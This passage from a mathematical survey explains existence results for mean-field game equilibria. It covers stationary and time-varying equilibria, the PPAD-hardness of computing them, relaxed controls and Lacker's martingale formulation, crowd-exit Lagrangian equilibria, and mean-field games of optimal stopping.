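The closed graph property requires limits of optimal actions to remain optimal as z changes. Whether an action is optimal depends on the lowest cost obtainable from each state onwards, and so on the whole future of the population. Discounting makes the operator in the equation for these lowest costs a contraction, so Banach's theorem gives a unique solution for every z. Saldi and colleagues prove that these solutions converge uniformly on compact sets of states when the flows converge. A limit of responses therefore puts all its weight on optimal state-action pairs, as in the one-shot game with different payoff functions.

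A fixed point z gives a strategy by conditioning on the state. Each joint distribution z_t splits into its state marginal μ_t and a distribution π_t(· | s) of actions for each state s, just as a joint distribution of players and actions splits into λ and a profile. With finitely many states, π_t(a | s) = z_t(s, a)/μ_t(s). The strategy π is optimal because each z_t puts all its weight on optimal state-action pairs, and it generates μ because the state marginals of z agree with the transitions.

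*Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs* (2023) addresses the existence of equilibria with several populations. For players who care about their long-run average cost, *Mean Field Games with Ergodic cost for Discrete Time Markov Processes* (2015) proves existence under further conditions. Saldi and colleagues doubt that these conditions, which involve a specific topology on strategies, hold under reasonable assumptions.

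### Stationary equilibria

In many economic models the population distribution does not change over time, although individuals keep moving between states. A stationary equilibrium is a strategy π and a single distribution μ such that π is optimal when the population stays at μ forever, and

μ(s′) = sum over s and a of μ(s) π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, μ).

This equation makes μ invariant, meaning that one period of play leaves it unchanged. In a stationary equilibrium the starting distribution is part of the solution, whereas a time-varying equilibrium starts from a given μ_0 and the later distributions follow from it.

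With finitely many states, Jovanovic and Rosenthal's technique applies almost unchanged. Let z be a joint distribution of states and actions with state marginal μ. The map sends z to every z′ whose state marginal is the distribution reached from z in one period and which puts all its weight on actions that are optimal against the constant path μ. At a fixed point, the state distribution therefore stays constant and all weight is on actions that are optimal against it. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists when rewards and transitions are continuous.

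An invariant distribution may not exist when the set of states is unbounded. Suppose a firm's size is 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that each period it rises by 1 with probability q and falls by 1 otherwise, except that a firm at size 0 stays there instead of falling. If q = 0.4, each size is 2/3 as common as the one below it, and the invariant share at size n is (1/3)(2/3)^n. If q = 0.6, each size would have to be 1.5 times as common as the one below it, so the shares could not add up to 1. If every firm's best choice is an investment that gives q = 0.6, there is no stationary equilibrium. The distribution in each period is still well defined, so a time-varying equilibrium can exist while firms keep growing.

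Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, rule out such growth with conditions they describe as decreasing returns to larger states. In one of their examples, firms invest to raise the quality s of their product. A firm's profit before investment costs is proportional to (s + 1)^θ divided by the average of the same expression over all firms. If θ is below 1, each further unit of quality adds less profit than the last, and very large firms do not find it worthwhile to invest enough to keep growing. Every stationary distribution then has little mass at large states, which gives the compactness needed for a fixed-point proof. Jovanovic and Rosenthal had avoided the problem by assuming compact sets.

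### Computing an equilibrium

The fixed-point theorems give no efficient method of finding an equilibrium, which is hard because the strategy must be a best response to the population path it generates. In a finite game, a candidate π is easy to check by computing the population path forwards in time and the best response to it backwards, then comparing the rewards of the two strategies. The largest gain from deviating is called the exploitability of π, and it is 0 exactly when π is an equilibrium.

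The relevant complexity class for computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes it as a class of problems whose solutions exist because of a specific combinatorial principle. NP-completeness, the usual standard of computational difficulty, does not fit. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes.

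The principle is that in a directed graph where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out, a path that starts at a node with no edge in must end somewhere. The graph can have exponentially many nodes, so following the path may take too long. Sperner's lemma can be proved this way, by following a path through neighbouring small triangles to one with all three labels.

A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD reduces to it. Researchers conjecture that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players.

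Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) show in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that mean-field games are no easier in general. In the stationary case, satisfying the invariance condition alone is PPAD-complete. Even if the strategy is fixed and nobody optimises, it is hard to find a μ that the transitions approximately preserve, because the transition probabilities depend on μ. If they did not, the task would only require solving a system of linear equations. The proof encodes a circuit by assigning each gate a state, and the share of players in that state represents the gate's value. An invariant distribution then gives values that are consistent for all gates.

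Over a finite horizon, the problem is PPAD-complete even with just two periods and transitions that do not depend on μ, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rewards. Yardim and colleagues turn any two-player game into a mean-field game with rewards linear in μ. Half of the population starts in a state representing player 1 and half in one representing player 2. In the first period, each person moves to a state representing one of their player's strategies. In the second, their reward is that strategy's expected payoff against the choices of the other half.

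In matching pennies, for example, player 1 wants the two choices to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Half the population represents each player. A person who represents player 1 and chooses heads receives a payoff equal to the fraction of player 2's representatives who chose heads. In equilibrium, a quarter of the population is in each of the four strategy states, which corresponds to the Nash equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin.

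The hardness proof for linear rewards applies when the required accuracy ε is part of the input, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. With more complicated rewards, built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima, the problem is hard even when the allowed error is some fixed constant divided by the number of states.

These are worst-case results, and games with more structure can be much easier. The table compares the hard cases with two easier ones that Yardim and colleagues list.

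| Game | Assumptions | Finding an approximate equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Lipschitz rewards and transitions | PPAD-complete |
| Two periods | Transitions independent of μ | PPAD-complete |
| Finite horizon | Transitions independent of μ, monotone rewards | Continuous-time learning methods reach error ε in time of order 1/ε |
| Stationary | Lipschitz rewards and transitions, strong regularisation | Iterations of order log(1/ε), but for a modified game |

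Monotone rewards satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition. Regularisation, such as Cui and Koeppl's entropy term, shifts the equilibrium, and more computation does not remove this shift.

Other methods converge without these assumptions but have no useful bound on their running time. Wang and Wellman keep a short list of strategies, find an equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, add a best response to that equilibrium, and repeat. They prove that this converges to an equilibrium of the full game if every step is exact. In a finite game the list must eventually contain every useful plan, but the example with ten states and ten periods has 2^100 plans, and each restricted game is itself a fixed-point problem.

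## Games in continuous time: relaxed controls

Doncel and colleagues studied players who jump between finitely many states. In many models the state is instead a position or a sum of money that changes continuously and partly at random. Existence proofs for these games use relaxed controls, which include the limits of plans that switch ever faster. The proofs also use the joint distribution of controls and states, because this makes the set of best responses convex.

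Suppose a player acts at every time from 0 to T. A relaxed control is a measure q on pairs of a time and an action that gives each time interval its own length:

q([s, t] × A) = t − s.

The number q([s, t] × B) is the amount of time between s and t that the player spends on actions in B. Any such measure splits as q(dt, da) = q_t(da) dt, where q_t is a probability distribution over actions at time t. A strict control α is the special case in which q_t is the point mass at α(t).

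A relaxed control has the same mathematical form as a profile, with instants of time in place of players. The set of relaxed controls therefore has the same weak topology and is compact if A is compact.

### Switching ever faster

Divide the time from 0 to 1 into n equal parts, and let α_n equal 1 in the first half of each part and −1 in the second half. As n grows, α_n converges, like the alternating profiles of players, to the relaxed control q* that puts weight 1/2 on each action at every instant. To check this, take any continuous function φ(t, a) and compare

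∫₀¹ φ(t, α_n(t)) dt with ∫₀¹ ½ [φ(t, 1) + φ(t, −1)] dt.

In each part, α_n uses the action 1 for the first half and the action −1 for the second half, which begins 1/(2n) later. The two integrals therefore differ by at most half the largest change in φ over a time of 1/(2n), and this bound tends to 0 as n grows. For φ(t, a) = ta, the first integral is −1/(4n), which is −0.025 for n = 10 and −0.0025 for n = 100, and the second is 0.

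In the sawtooth problem, the player's position under a relaxed control moves at the average speed ∫ a q_t(da), and the cost is

∫₀¹ [ x(t)² + ∫ (1 − a²)² q_t(da) ] dt.

The cost under q* is 0, and q* is the only relaxed control with this cost. A cost of 0 requires x(t) = 0 throughout, so the average speed must be 0 at almost every time. It also requires all the weight to be on 1 and −1. Since strict controls come arbitrarily close to q*, relaxed controls add the missing minimum without lowering the infimum.

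### The state equation

Lacker proves existence for games in which a player's state X follows the stochastic differential equation

dX_t = b(t, X_t, μ_t, α_t) dt + σ(t, X_t, μ_t, α_t) dW_t.

Here W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose changes over separate time intervals are independent. Its change over an interval of length h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h. Over a short time dt the state therefore moves by b dt on average, with variance σ² dt. The functions b and σ are the drift and the volatility. The mean field μ is a probability distribution over whole paths, and μ_t is the distribution of states at time t. Against a given μ, the player maximises

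E [ ∫₀ᵀ f(t, X_t, μ_t, α_t) dt + g(X_T, μ_T) ].

A relaxed control averages b and f under q_t. It also averages the variance σ² of the noise, rather than σ. If the player switches rapidly between σ = 0 and σ = 2, spending half the time on each, the variance grows at the rate (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A constant σ equal to the average, 1, would make it grow at the rate 1.

### The controlled martingale problem

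Taking limits in this equation is awkward because each equilibrium in a sequence may have a different noise W. The controlled martingale problem describes the same random motion without using W.

A martingale is a random process whose expected future value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The wealth of a gambler who plays only fair games is an example. Now take a smooth function φ of the state. For a one-dimensional state, φ(X_t) changes over a short time dt by Lφ dt on average, where

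Lφ(t, x, μ, a) = b(t, x, μ, a) φ′(x) + ½ σ(t, x, μ, a)² φ″(x).

The first term is the effect of the drift. The second appears because equally likely moves up and down raise the average of a function that curves upwards. For example, with no drift and φ(x) = x², Lφ is σ², the rate at which the variance of the state grows.

Subtracting the accumulated expected changes from φ(X_t) leaves only the unpredictable part:

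M_t = φ(X_t) − ∫ over [0, t] × A of Lφ(s, X_s, μ_s, a) q(ds, da).

If X follows the state equation, M is a martingale. Conversely, if M is a martingale for every smooth φ that is 0 outside a bounded set, then X follows the state equation for some noise. Functions φ that equal x or x² on a large interval determine the drift and the variance.

The player now chooses a probability distribution P over pairs (q, x), where q is a relaxed control and x is a state path. Lacker calls P admissible against μ if the starting state has the given distribution λ and M is a martingale under P for every φ. If actions are unbounded, their average size must also be finite. Let R(μ) be the set of admissible P.

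M is a martingale under P exactly when

E_P [ (M_t − M_s) h ] = 0

for all times s < t and every bounded continuous h that depends only on the control and the path up to time s. Because h may depend on past controls, these equations stop a player from choosing actions with advance knowledge of the noise.

Each equation is linear in P, so any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, and R(μ) is convex. Mixing P and P′ corresponds to tossing a coin at the start and following one of two complete plans, the operation that preserved the payoff in the room game. The expected payoff is also linear in P, so the player's problem is a linear programme, as it was for occupation measures, though with infinitely many variables and constraints.

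### The proof when everything is bounded

Suppose that A is compact, b and σ are bounded and Lipschitz continuous in x, and b, σ, f and g are continuous in (x, μ, a).

If |b| and |σ| are at most B, all the sets R(μ) lie in one compact set. The relaxed controls already form a compact set, so only the paths need an argument. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a set of paths with bounded starting points has compact closure if a common bound on how far the paths move in a time h shrinks to zero with h. Here the mean squared movement over a time h is at most 2B²(h² + h), for every control and every behaviour of the population. The same bound holds from any random starting time that does not depend on the future, so by a criterion of David Aldous the distributions of paths are tight and therefore have compact closure.

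To show that R has a closed graph, let μ^n converge to μ and let P^n in R(μ^n) converge to P. Since M depends continuously on the population, the control and the path, we can pass to the limit in each equation E[(M_t − M_s)h] = 0. Hence P belongs to R(μ).

Berge's theorem also needs lower hemicontinuity, meaning that every P in R(μ) is a limit of distributions in R(μ^n). Lacker constructs these distributions by keeping the control and noise of P and solving the state equation again with μ^n in place of μ. Suppose, for example, that σ is constant, that b has Lipschitz constant 1 in x, and that replacing μ by μ^n changes b by at most δ. By Gronwall's inequality, the new path stays within (e − 1)δ of the old one up to time 1. The resulting distributions therefore converge to P as δ tends to 0.

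**Best responses.** The expected payoff is continuous in μ and P, so by Berge's theorem the set R*(μ) of optimal distributions is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous in μ. It is convex because the payoff is linear in P.

**The fixed point.** Let F(μ) be the set of path distributions obtained by discarding the control from each member of R*(μ). This operation is linear and continuous, so F inherits the properties of R*. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem also requires a compact convex set that F maps into itself. The union of all the sets R(μ) may not be convex, because a mixture of distributions that are admissible against different populations may not be admissible against any single one.

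Lacker uses a larger set, defined by inequalities that do not involve μ. It contains every path distribution that starts from λ, satisfies a fixed moment bound, and has the property that, for each nonnegative φ, φ(X_t) + C_φ t never decreases in expectation, given the past. The constant C_φ is a bound on |Lφ|. The set is convex because its conditions are linear, and it is compact by a theorem of Daniel Stroock and S. R. S. Varadhan. The fixed-point theorem then gives a μ in F(μ), which means that some P is optimal against μ and has μ as its distribution of paths. This P is an equilibrium, which Lacker calls a relaxed solution.

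The argument uses linearity of the payoff only to make R*(μ) convex, and concavity in P is enough for that. Lacker lists mean–variance objectives among the possible extensions. Variance is a concave function of the distribution, so the payoff is concave if the objective rewards variance. Concavity fails for an investor who dislikes variance, just as it did for the player in the crowd-avoidance game who lost payoff by randomising.

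### Unbounded states and actions

Lacker's general existence result, Theorem 3.6, drops the bounds. Stated for a one-dimensional state, it assumes the following, where |μ|^p is the average of |x|^p under μ, c and c′ are positive constants, and continuity in μ refers to the p-Wasserstein distance:

- b, σ, f and g are continuous in (x, μ, a), and b and σ are Lipschitz continuous in x.
- b grows at most linearly in |x|, |a| and (|μ|^p)^(1/p), and σ² grows at most like the power r of these quantities, with r between 0 and 2.
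- |g| is at most c(1 + |x|^p + |μ|^p).
- f is at most c(1 + |x|^p + |μ|^p) − c′|a|^p′ and at least −c(1 + |x|^p + |μ|^p + |a|^p′).
- A is a closed subset of a Euclidean space.
- The average of |x|^p′ under λ is finite, and p′ > p, with p at least 1 and at least r.

Under these assumptions a relaxed equilibrium exists. In a typical case, effort costs a² (so p′ = 2), other payoffs grow at most linearly in the state (so p = 1), and σ is bounded. The volatility may be 0 and may depend on the action and the population.

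The proof cuts off b and σ at size n and restricts actions to a ball whose radius grows like √n. Each truncated game satisfies the assumptions of the bounded case, so it has an equilibrium P_n. The main difficulty is to show that actions do not grow without limit along this sequence.

To bound them, Lacker compares P_n with the plan of always choosing one fixed action, which earns no more than P_n because P_n is optimal. Let m_p be the average of |a|^p over time and players under P_n, and define m_p′ in the same way. The fixed plan earns at least −C(1 + m_p), where m_p appears because the population's movement depends on its actions. P_n earns at most C(1 + m_p) minus a positive multiple of m_p′. Together these bounds give m_p′ ≤ C′(1 + m_p), where C′ does not depend on n.

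With p = 1, p′ = 2 and C′ = 10, for example, the average of a² is at most 10 + 10m, where m is the average of |a|. Since the average of a² is at least m², m can be at most about 10.9. If both exponents were 2, the inequality would read m_2 ≤ 10 + 10m_2, where m_2 is the average of a². Every positive number satisfies this inequality, so it gives no bound on m_2. The assumption p′ > p excludes this case. Lacker gives a game with p′ = p that has no equilibrium, which a later section discusses.

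The bound makes the sequence P_n relatively compact, so a subsequence converges to some P. To show that P is optimal, Lacker takes any competing plan, replaces actions too large for the nth game with allowed ones, and leaves the noise unchanged. The modified plan earns no more than P_n, so in the limit the original plan earns no more than P.

A player's randomisation in an equilibrium P may depend on the whole past, but a behavioural strategy can replace it. Lacker averages the distributions q_t over all players who are in state x at time t, as in the formula for finite states, to get q̂(t, x). A theorem of Gerard Brunick and Steven Shreve then provides a process that uses q̂ and has the same state distribution as the original at every time, so the payoff and the mean field do not change. A later section covers the step to a strict control.

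### The earlier argument with nondegenerate noise

Lacker found that Carmona and Lacker (2013), *A probabilistic weak formulation of mean field games and applications*, had already allowed several optimal controls. The paper starts with the driftless equation dX_t = σ(t, X) dW_t. If σ is invertible, Girsanov's theorem lets one add a drift by reweighting the paths of the solution, so all controls share the same set of paths and change only their probabilities.

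This method does not work if players control the volatility. The fluctuations of a single path over any time interval almost surely determine its volatility, so the path distributions for σ = 1 and σ = 2 are concentrated on disjoint sets, and no reweighting turns one into the other. The method also fails if players control the drift in a direction where σ = 0. Carmona and Lacker therefore assume that σ is invertible and depends on neither the control nor the mean field, and that σ⁻¹b is bounded.

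They also need a compact convex action set, and the set of actions that maximise the Hamiltonian f + z·σ⁻¹b must be convex for every z. The Hamiltonian is the current reward plus the value of moving the state, and an optimal player maximises it at each instant. With the sawtooth penalty, the set of maximisers is not convex at z = 0, since it contains only the two speeds 1 and −1. When these assumptions hold, the theorem gives an equilibrium in strict controls.

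The noise also allows the drift and rewards to jump as the state varies and to depend on the state's whole history. In a model of flocking birds, for instance, each bird can respond to its k nearest neighbours.

Lacker later combined some of this generality with relaxed controls. He assumed that A is compact and that the volatility is uniformly nondegenerate and does not depend on the control, though it may depend on the mean field. This noise spreads the population out, so μ_t has a density at every t > 0 and the data need to be continuous only at distributions with densities. The result therefore covers payoffs that depend on a player's rank, because rank is discontinuous only at distributions with point masses.

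### Games without noise

If σ = 0, a player using a strict control follows a definite path, so an equilibrium can be described by a probability distribution Q over trajectories. Q is a Lagrangian equilibrium if it gives probability 1 to trajectories that are optimal against the population flow m_t, where m_t is the distribution of positions at time t under Q. The Lagrangian approach is classical in optimal transport, and researchers applied it to road traffic and incompressible fluids before mean-field games.

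Mazanti (2024), in *A note on existence and asymptotic behavior of Lagrangian equilibria*, proves that equilibria exist in a model of a crowd leaving a building. Each person minimises the time to reach an exit plus a penalty that depends on the exit. A person at x can move at speed at most K(m_t, x), which falls as the crowd around x becomes denser.

Suppose everyone starts in the middle of a corridor with exits at −1 and 1. The maximum speed is 1 minus half the local crowding, where a person at distance d counts as max(1 − d, 0). If everyone goes right, they move at speed 1/2 and need 2 units of time to exit. One person who goes left instead escapes the crowd and needs only about 1.22, so this is not an equilibrium. If half go each way, both groups need about 1.48 and nobody can do better. The equilibrium Q puts probability 1/2 on each of the two trajectories.

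Under Q, a player draws one trajectory at the start and follows it to an exit, rather than randomising at each instant. A relaxed control that gives equal weight to the left and right velocities at every instant has average velocity 0, so the player would stay in the middle forever. Lacker's framework contains both kinds of randomness, since P draws a pair (q, x) at random and q may randomise at each instant.

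If the space is compact and speeds have a common bound, the one-shot proof carries over with trajectories in place of actions. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the possible trajectories form a compact set, so the distributions over them that start from m_0 form a compact convex set. The best responses to Q are the distributions in this set that put all their weight on optimal trajectories. Mazanti extends the existence result to spaces that need not be compact.

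The argument requires an optimal trajectory. The exit model has one because a limit of trajectories that obey the speed limit also obeys it, and because the cost does not depend on speed. The sawtooth problem has no optimal trajectory, so Q cannot be concentrated on optimal trajectories, and one needs relaxed controls.

The crowding at x must be an average of the density over a neighbourhood of x. In Roger Hughes's model, the maximum speed at x falls linearly with the density at x itself. According to Mazanti, this rule is too irregular for general existence results, both in Hughes's model and in the corresponding mean-field game.

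### Responding to what others do

In all the games above, the population's states affect each player, but its current actions can matter too. In a stock trading model that Carmona and Lacker study, a trader who buys at rate α pays a transaction cost c(α) on top of the price, and the price drifts at a rate proportional to the average of c′(α) over all traders. If c(α) = α², a trader's holdings gain value in proportion to the average buying rate.

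Interaction through controls is harder to handle because controls can jump, whereas states move continuously. If the distributions μ^n of state paths converge to μ, then μ^n_t converges to μ_t uniformly in t. Distributions of relaxed controls can converge without the population's action distribution converging to the limit at any single time. Suppose everyone follows the control α_n, which alternates between 1 and −1 faster and faster as n grows. At every instant the population's actions form a point mass at 1 or at −1, but the limit is an even mixture of the two at every instant.

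A payoff that depends on the actions at each instant may then jump in the limit. If players receive −m_t², where m_t is the average action at time t, the payoff rate is −1 for every n and 0 in the limit. If a player with action a receives a·m_t, a player who alternates in step with the crowd earns 1 at every instant, but in the limit the player and the crowd mix evenly and independently, and the player earns 0. The earlier example of two functions switching together fails for the same reason.

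Carmona and Lacker avoid the second problem by assuming that the running reward is a sum f₁(t, x, μ, a) + f₂(t, x, μ, q), where q is now the distribution of everybody's actions at time t. Under this assumption, the others' actions do not affect which action maximises a player's Hamiltonian. The trading model satisfies it because the average buying rate multiplies the trader's holdings, not the trader's own rate.

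Fu (2020), in *Extended Mean Field Games with Singular Controls*, notes that the relaxed approach might not work when players respond to the distribution of ordinary controls, but shows that it works for singular controls. A singular control is a cumulative total, such as the number of shares sold so far, that never decreases but may jump, as when a trader sells a block at once. Bounded totals of this kind form a compact set in the M₁ topology, in which increasingly steep continuous rises can converge to a jump. In Fu's model, a trader's position can also jump the other way when a hidden order goes through. When paths jump in opposite directions, their sum may not converge in M₁ to the sum of their limits. The proof therefore first replaces each total by its average over the last 1/k units of time, which is continuous, and then lets k grow.

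Bo, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Mean Field Game of Controls with State Reflections*, let drift, volatility and cost all depend on the joint distribution ρ_t of states and actions. The unknown in their fixed-point argument is a distribution over pairs of a state path and a relaxed control. At time t it gives a distribution over pairs of a state and a probability distribution over actions, and averaging over the latter yields ρ_t. They then follow Lacker's steps on this larger space and state that a relaxed equilibrium exists under either of two conditions:

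- **Separation:** ρ_t enters through the average of a function b₃ of the player's own state and action and of another player's state x′ and action u′.
- **Lipschitz dependence:** the drift and the volatility are Lipschitz continuous in ρ_t.

A drift of m_t² satisfies the Lipschitz condition when actions lie between −1 and 1, but it equals 1 against every alternating crowd and 0 against the limit. The set of admissible distributions therefore does not have a closed graph, and this step of the proof fails. The separation condition requires b₃ to change by at most a constant M times the squared distance between two pairs (x′, u′), which is true only of constant functions. If a segment of length d is cut into k pieces, the total change along it is at most k·M(d/k)² = Md²/k, which tends to 0 as k grows. Taken literally, the condition removes the others' actions from the model.

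The closed-graph step does work if the drift is b₁(t, x, μ, u) plus the population average of b₃(t, x, μ, x′, u′), with b₃ bounded and continuous. Others' actions then enter only through an average that does not involve the player's own action. This average is linear in ρ_t, and its integral over time converges when the relaxed controls converge weakly. Bo and colleagues assume an additive form of this kind when they derive an equilibrium in strict controls.

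Their model also has a floor that the state may not cross, such as a benchmark that a fund must not fall below. The floor A_t may itself be random. Whenever the state X touches it, a push of just the necessary size keeps X from falling below, and the player pays for these pushes. If Y_t is the starting value plus the accumulated drift and noise, without the pushes, then

X_t = Y_t + the largest value of max(A_s − Y_s, 0) over s ≤ t.

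With a floor at 0, if Y falls to −0.3 and then rises to 0.1, the total push is 0.3 and X ends at 0.4. The formula is Lipschitz continuous, so if two versions of Y never differ by more than δ and the floor is the same, the resulting states never differ by more than 2δ. Bo and colleagues therefore pose the martingale problem for Y and recover X from Y, so the reflection adds no new difficulty when they take limits.

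## Games in which players choose when to stop

In a stopping game, each player decides only when to leave and cannot come back. Firms choosing when to close are a standard example. Someone who chooses a speed or a position can sometimes avoid the crowd by taking an intermediate value, but a player in a stopping game can only stay or leave at each moment. If players prefer to stay when others leave, a pure equilibrium can easily fail to exist.

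### The stay-or-leave game

Suppose that everyone is present at time 0 and the game lasts until time 1. A player receives a flow payoff of 1 − 2m(t) while present, where m(t) is the share of players still present, and 0 after leaving. No pure strategy is an equilibrium. If everyone leaves at time 0, the flow payoff from staying is 1, so a single player who stayed until the end would earn 1. If everyone leaves at a later time s, or stays until the end (s = 1), each player earns −s and would do better by leaving at time 0.

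In equilibrium, half the players leave immediately and the other half stay to the end. The flow is then 0 throughout, so every leaving time gives a payoff of 0.

No other population path is an equilibrium. A player who leaves at time s receives

G(s) = ∫₀ˢ (1 − 2m(t)) dt.

The share m can only fall, so the flow can only rise, and G is convex. Unless G is constant, it reaches its maximum only at the ends of the interval, so players leave only at time 0 or time 1 and m is constant in between. If that constant were above 1/2, everyone would leave at time 0, and if it were below 1/2, everyone would stay until time 1. So m equals 1/2.

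Players may also leave gradually. If the flow is e^(−t) − 2m(t), half the players leave at once and the rest leave at rate 1, so m(t) = e^(−t)/2 and the flow stays at 0.

*Mean-field games of optimal stopping* (Bouveret, Dumitrescu and Tankov, 2018) calls this type of behaviour a war of attrition, because each departure gives the remaining players a reason to stay. In a bank run, departures encourage others to leave, and monotonicity arguments (covered in a later section) can then replace the convexity argument.

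### Randomised stopping times

A mixed strategy in the stay-or-leave game is a probability distribution μ over leaving times in [0, 1], and the set of these distributions is convex and compact, as before. If μ_n converges weakly to μ, the share still present converges at all but countably many times, for the same reason that the ranks did in the earlier game. The payoff G(s) is therefore jointly continuous in s and μ, and the one-shot theorem applies with leaving times as actions.

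When players also have a random state, their decision to leave may depend on what they have observed. A stopping time is a rule under which the decision to leave by time t depends only on events up to t. A randomised stopping time gives, for each path of the noise, the probability F(t) of having left by time t. F never decreases, and F(t) depends only on the path up to t. To follow such a rule, a player draws a number U uniformly from [0, 1] at the start and leaves when F(t) first reaches U. An ordinary stopping time is the special case in which F jumps from 0 to 1. Any weighted average of two randomised stopping times is also a randomised stopping time, so the set of them is convex.

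For compactness, consider the joint distribution of the noise and the leaving time τ. The distribution of the noise is the same for every strategy and leaving times lie in [0, T], so these joint distributions form a tight family. A limit must also not depend on future noise. This condition reads

E[g(τ) h H] = E[g(τ) h] E[H]

for every time t, every continuous g that is 0 after t, every bounded continuous function h of the noise up to t, and every bounded continuous function H of its later changes. Since E[H] is the same for all strategies, the equation is linear in the joint distribution and holds in the limit. The set of randomised stopping times is therefore convex and compact.

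### The obstacle problem

Bertucci (2017), in *Optimal stopping in mean field games, an obstacle problem approach*, describes equilibria with partial differential equations. Each player's state moves randomly in a bounded region Ω, following dX = √2 dW, and a player who hits the boundary leaves. Players minimise their total running cost f(x, m) up to the time they leave, where m(t, x) is the density of players still present, so its total mass falls over time. This version has no leaving cost. Bertucci also allows a leaving cost ψ, which can be absorbed into f if it is smooth.

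Let u(t, x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player at x. Since leaving is free, u is never positive. An equilibrium in mixed strategies satisfies three conditions:

- max(−∂_t u − Δu − f(m), u) = 0.
- ∂_t m − Δm ≤ 0 everywhere, with equality where u < 0.
- The integral of f(m)m over the region where u = 0 is 0.

The first condition is an obstacle problem, in which the function u cannot exceed an obstacle, here 0. Wherever u < 0, it solves a differential equation and staying is strictly better. Leaving is optimal where u = 0, and the condition implies f(m) ≥ 0 there.

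The second condition compares the density with pure diffusion, ∂_t m = Δm, which it would follow if no players left. Departures can only lower the density. Formally, ∂_t m − Δm = −Vm, where V ≥ 0 is the rate at which players leave, and V = 0 where u < 0.

Under the third condition, players remain in the region u = 0 only where f(m) = 0, because f(m) and m are both nonnegative there. These players are indifferent between staying and leaving, so they may leave at any rate V. In equilibrium, they leave at the rate that keeps f(m) at 0. For example, if f(x, m) = m(x) − c(t, x), the density in the indifference region equals c, so V = (Δc − ∂_t c)/c.

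The pure system replaces the third condition with m = 0 wherever u = 0, so everyone leaves as soon as leaving is optimal. Bertucci constructs a cost for which this system has no solution, in a stationary version of the game where new players keep arriving. If nobody leaves, players in a small ball are indifferent between staying and leaving, and players elsewhere strictly prefer to stay. The pure system requires the players in the ball to leave. But any departure reduces the crowd and lowers the cost, so everyone then strictly prefers to stay. In the mixed equilibrium, nobody leaves, although players in the ball would do equally well by leaving.

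Bertucci's theorem gives a mixed solution if Ω is bounded with a smooth boundary, the initial density is square-integrable, and f maps square-integrable densities continuously to square-integrable functions. If ψ depends on m, it must do so continuously, with values that have one time derivative and two space derivatives in L². The cost can then depend on the density at the player's exact position, provided the cost is continuous and grows at most linearly in the density.

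The proof first makes leaving gradual, which allows u to be positive. Players leave at rate 1/ε where u > 0, and at any rate between 0 and 1/ε where u = 0. Kakutani's theorem gives a solution (u_ε, m_ε) for each ε, and Bertucci then lets ε go to 0. Bouveret and colleagues found a gap in this step. The densities m_ε converge only weakly, which is not enough to show that the integral of f(m_ε)m_ε converges to the right limit, since the limit of a product of weakly convergent functions may differ from the product of their limits.

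Luo and colleagues close the gap for bounded initial densities, using the fact that players never return. The density at a later time is at most what diffusion alone would produce from the earlier density, and the total mass never increases. These two facts rule out ever faster oscillations in time, and a bound on the gradient of m_ε rules out ever finer oscillations in space. A subsequence therefore converges strongly in L², and the rest of Bertucci's argument applies.

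### A linear programme for leaving

Bouveret and colleagues avoid the differential equations by choosing an occupation measure, as in the earlier dynamic games. For each time t, let m̂_t(B) be the probability that the player is still present and has a state in B. Players now maximise a reward, and their payoff

∫₀ᵀ ∫ f(t, x, m_t) m̂_t(dx) dt

is linear in m̂. The constraint is that, for every suitable smooth function φ ≥ 0,

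∫ φ(0, x) m_0(dx) + ∫₀ᵀ ∫ (∂_t φ + Lφ) m̂_t(dx) dt ≥ 0,

where Lφ is the average rate of change of φ due to the movement of the state. For a player who uses a stopping time, the left side is the expected value of φ at the moment of leaving, which cannot be negative.

The stay-or-leave game has no state, so the constraint becomes φ(0) + ∫₀¹ φ′(t) m̂(t) dt ≥ 0. It holds for every φ ≥ 0 exactly when m̂ is non-increasing and takes values in [0, 1]. A pure strategy is a function that equals 1 until some time s and 0 afterwards, and every admissible m̂ is a mixture of these step functions.

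The admissible set is convex because the constraints are linear. It is compact if the drift and volatility are bounded and Lipschitz continuous in the state, and if the average of ln(1 + |x|) under the initial distribution is finite. The fixed-point map sends m to the set of admissible m̂ that maximise the payoff against m. This set is convex, so it only remains to show that the map has a closed graph.

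Here again two weakly convergent objects, m and m̂, appear in a product. Bouveret and colleagues assume that f is a finite sum of terms

f̄(t, ∫ ḡ(y) m_t(dy)) g(x),

with g and ḡ bounded and twice continuously differentiable with bounded derivatives, and f̄ bounded and continuous in the average. Because players cannot return, the averages of g and ḡ have bounded variation in time, meaning that their total movement up and down is limited. A subsequence of them therefore converges at almost every time, which the averages of rapidly switching controls need not do. The payoffs then converge, and the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem gives an equilibrium.

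In a bounded region with nondegenerate noise, every such equilibrium also satisfies Bertucci's conditions, with costs replaced by rewards. *Control and optimal stopping Mean Field Games* (Dumitrescu, Leutscher and Tankov, 2020) extends the method to players who also control their movement, and shows that it gives the same equilibria as a martingale formulation like Lacker's.

### One major player and many minor players

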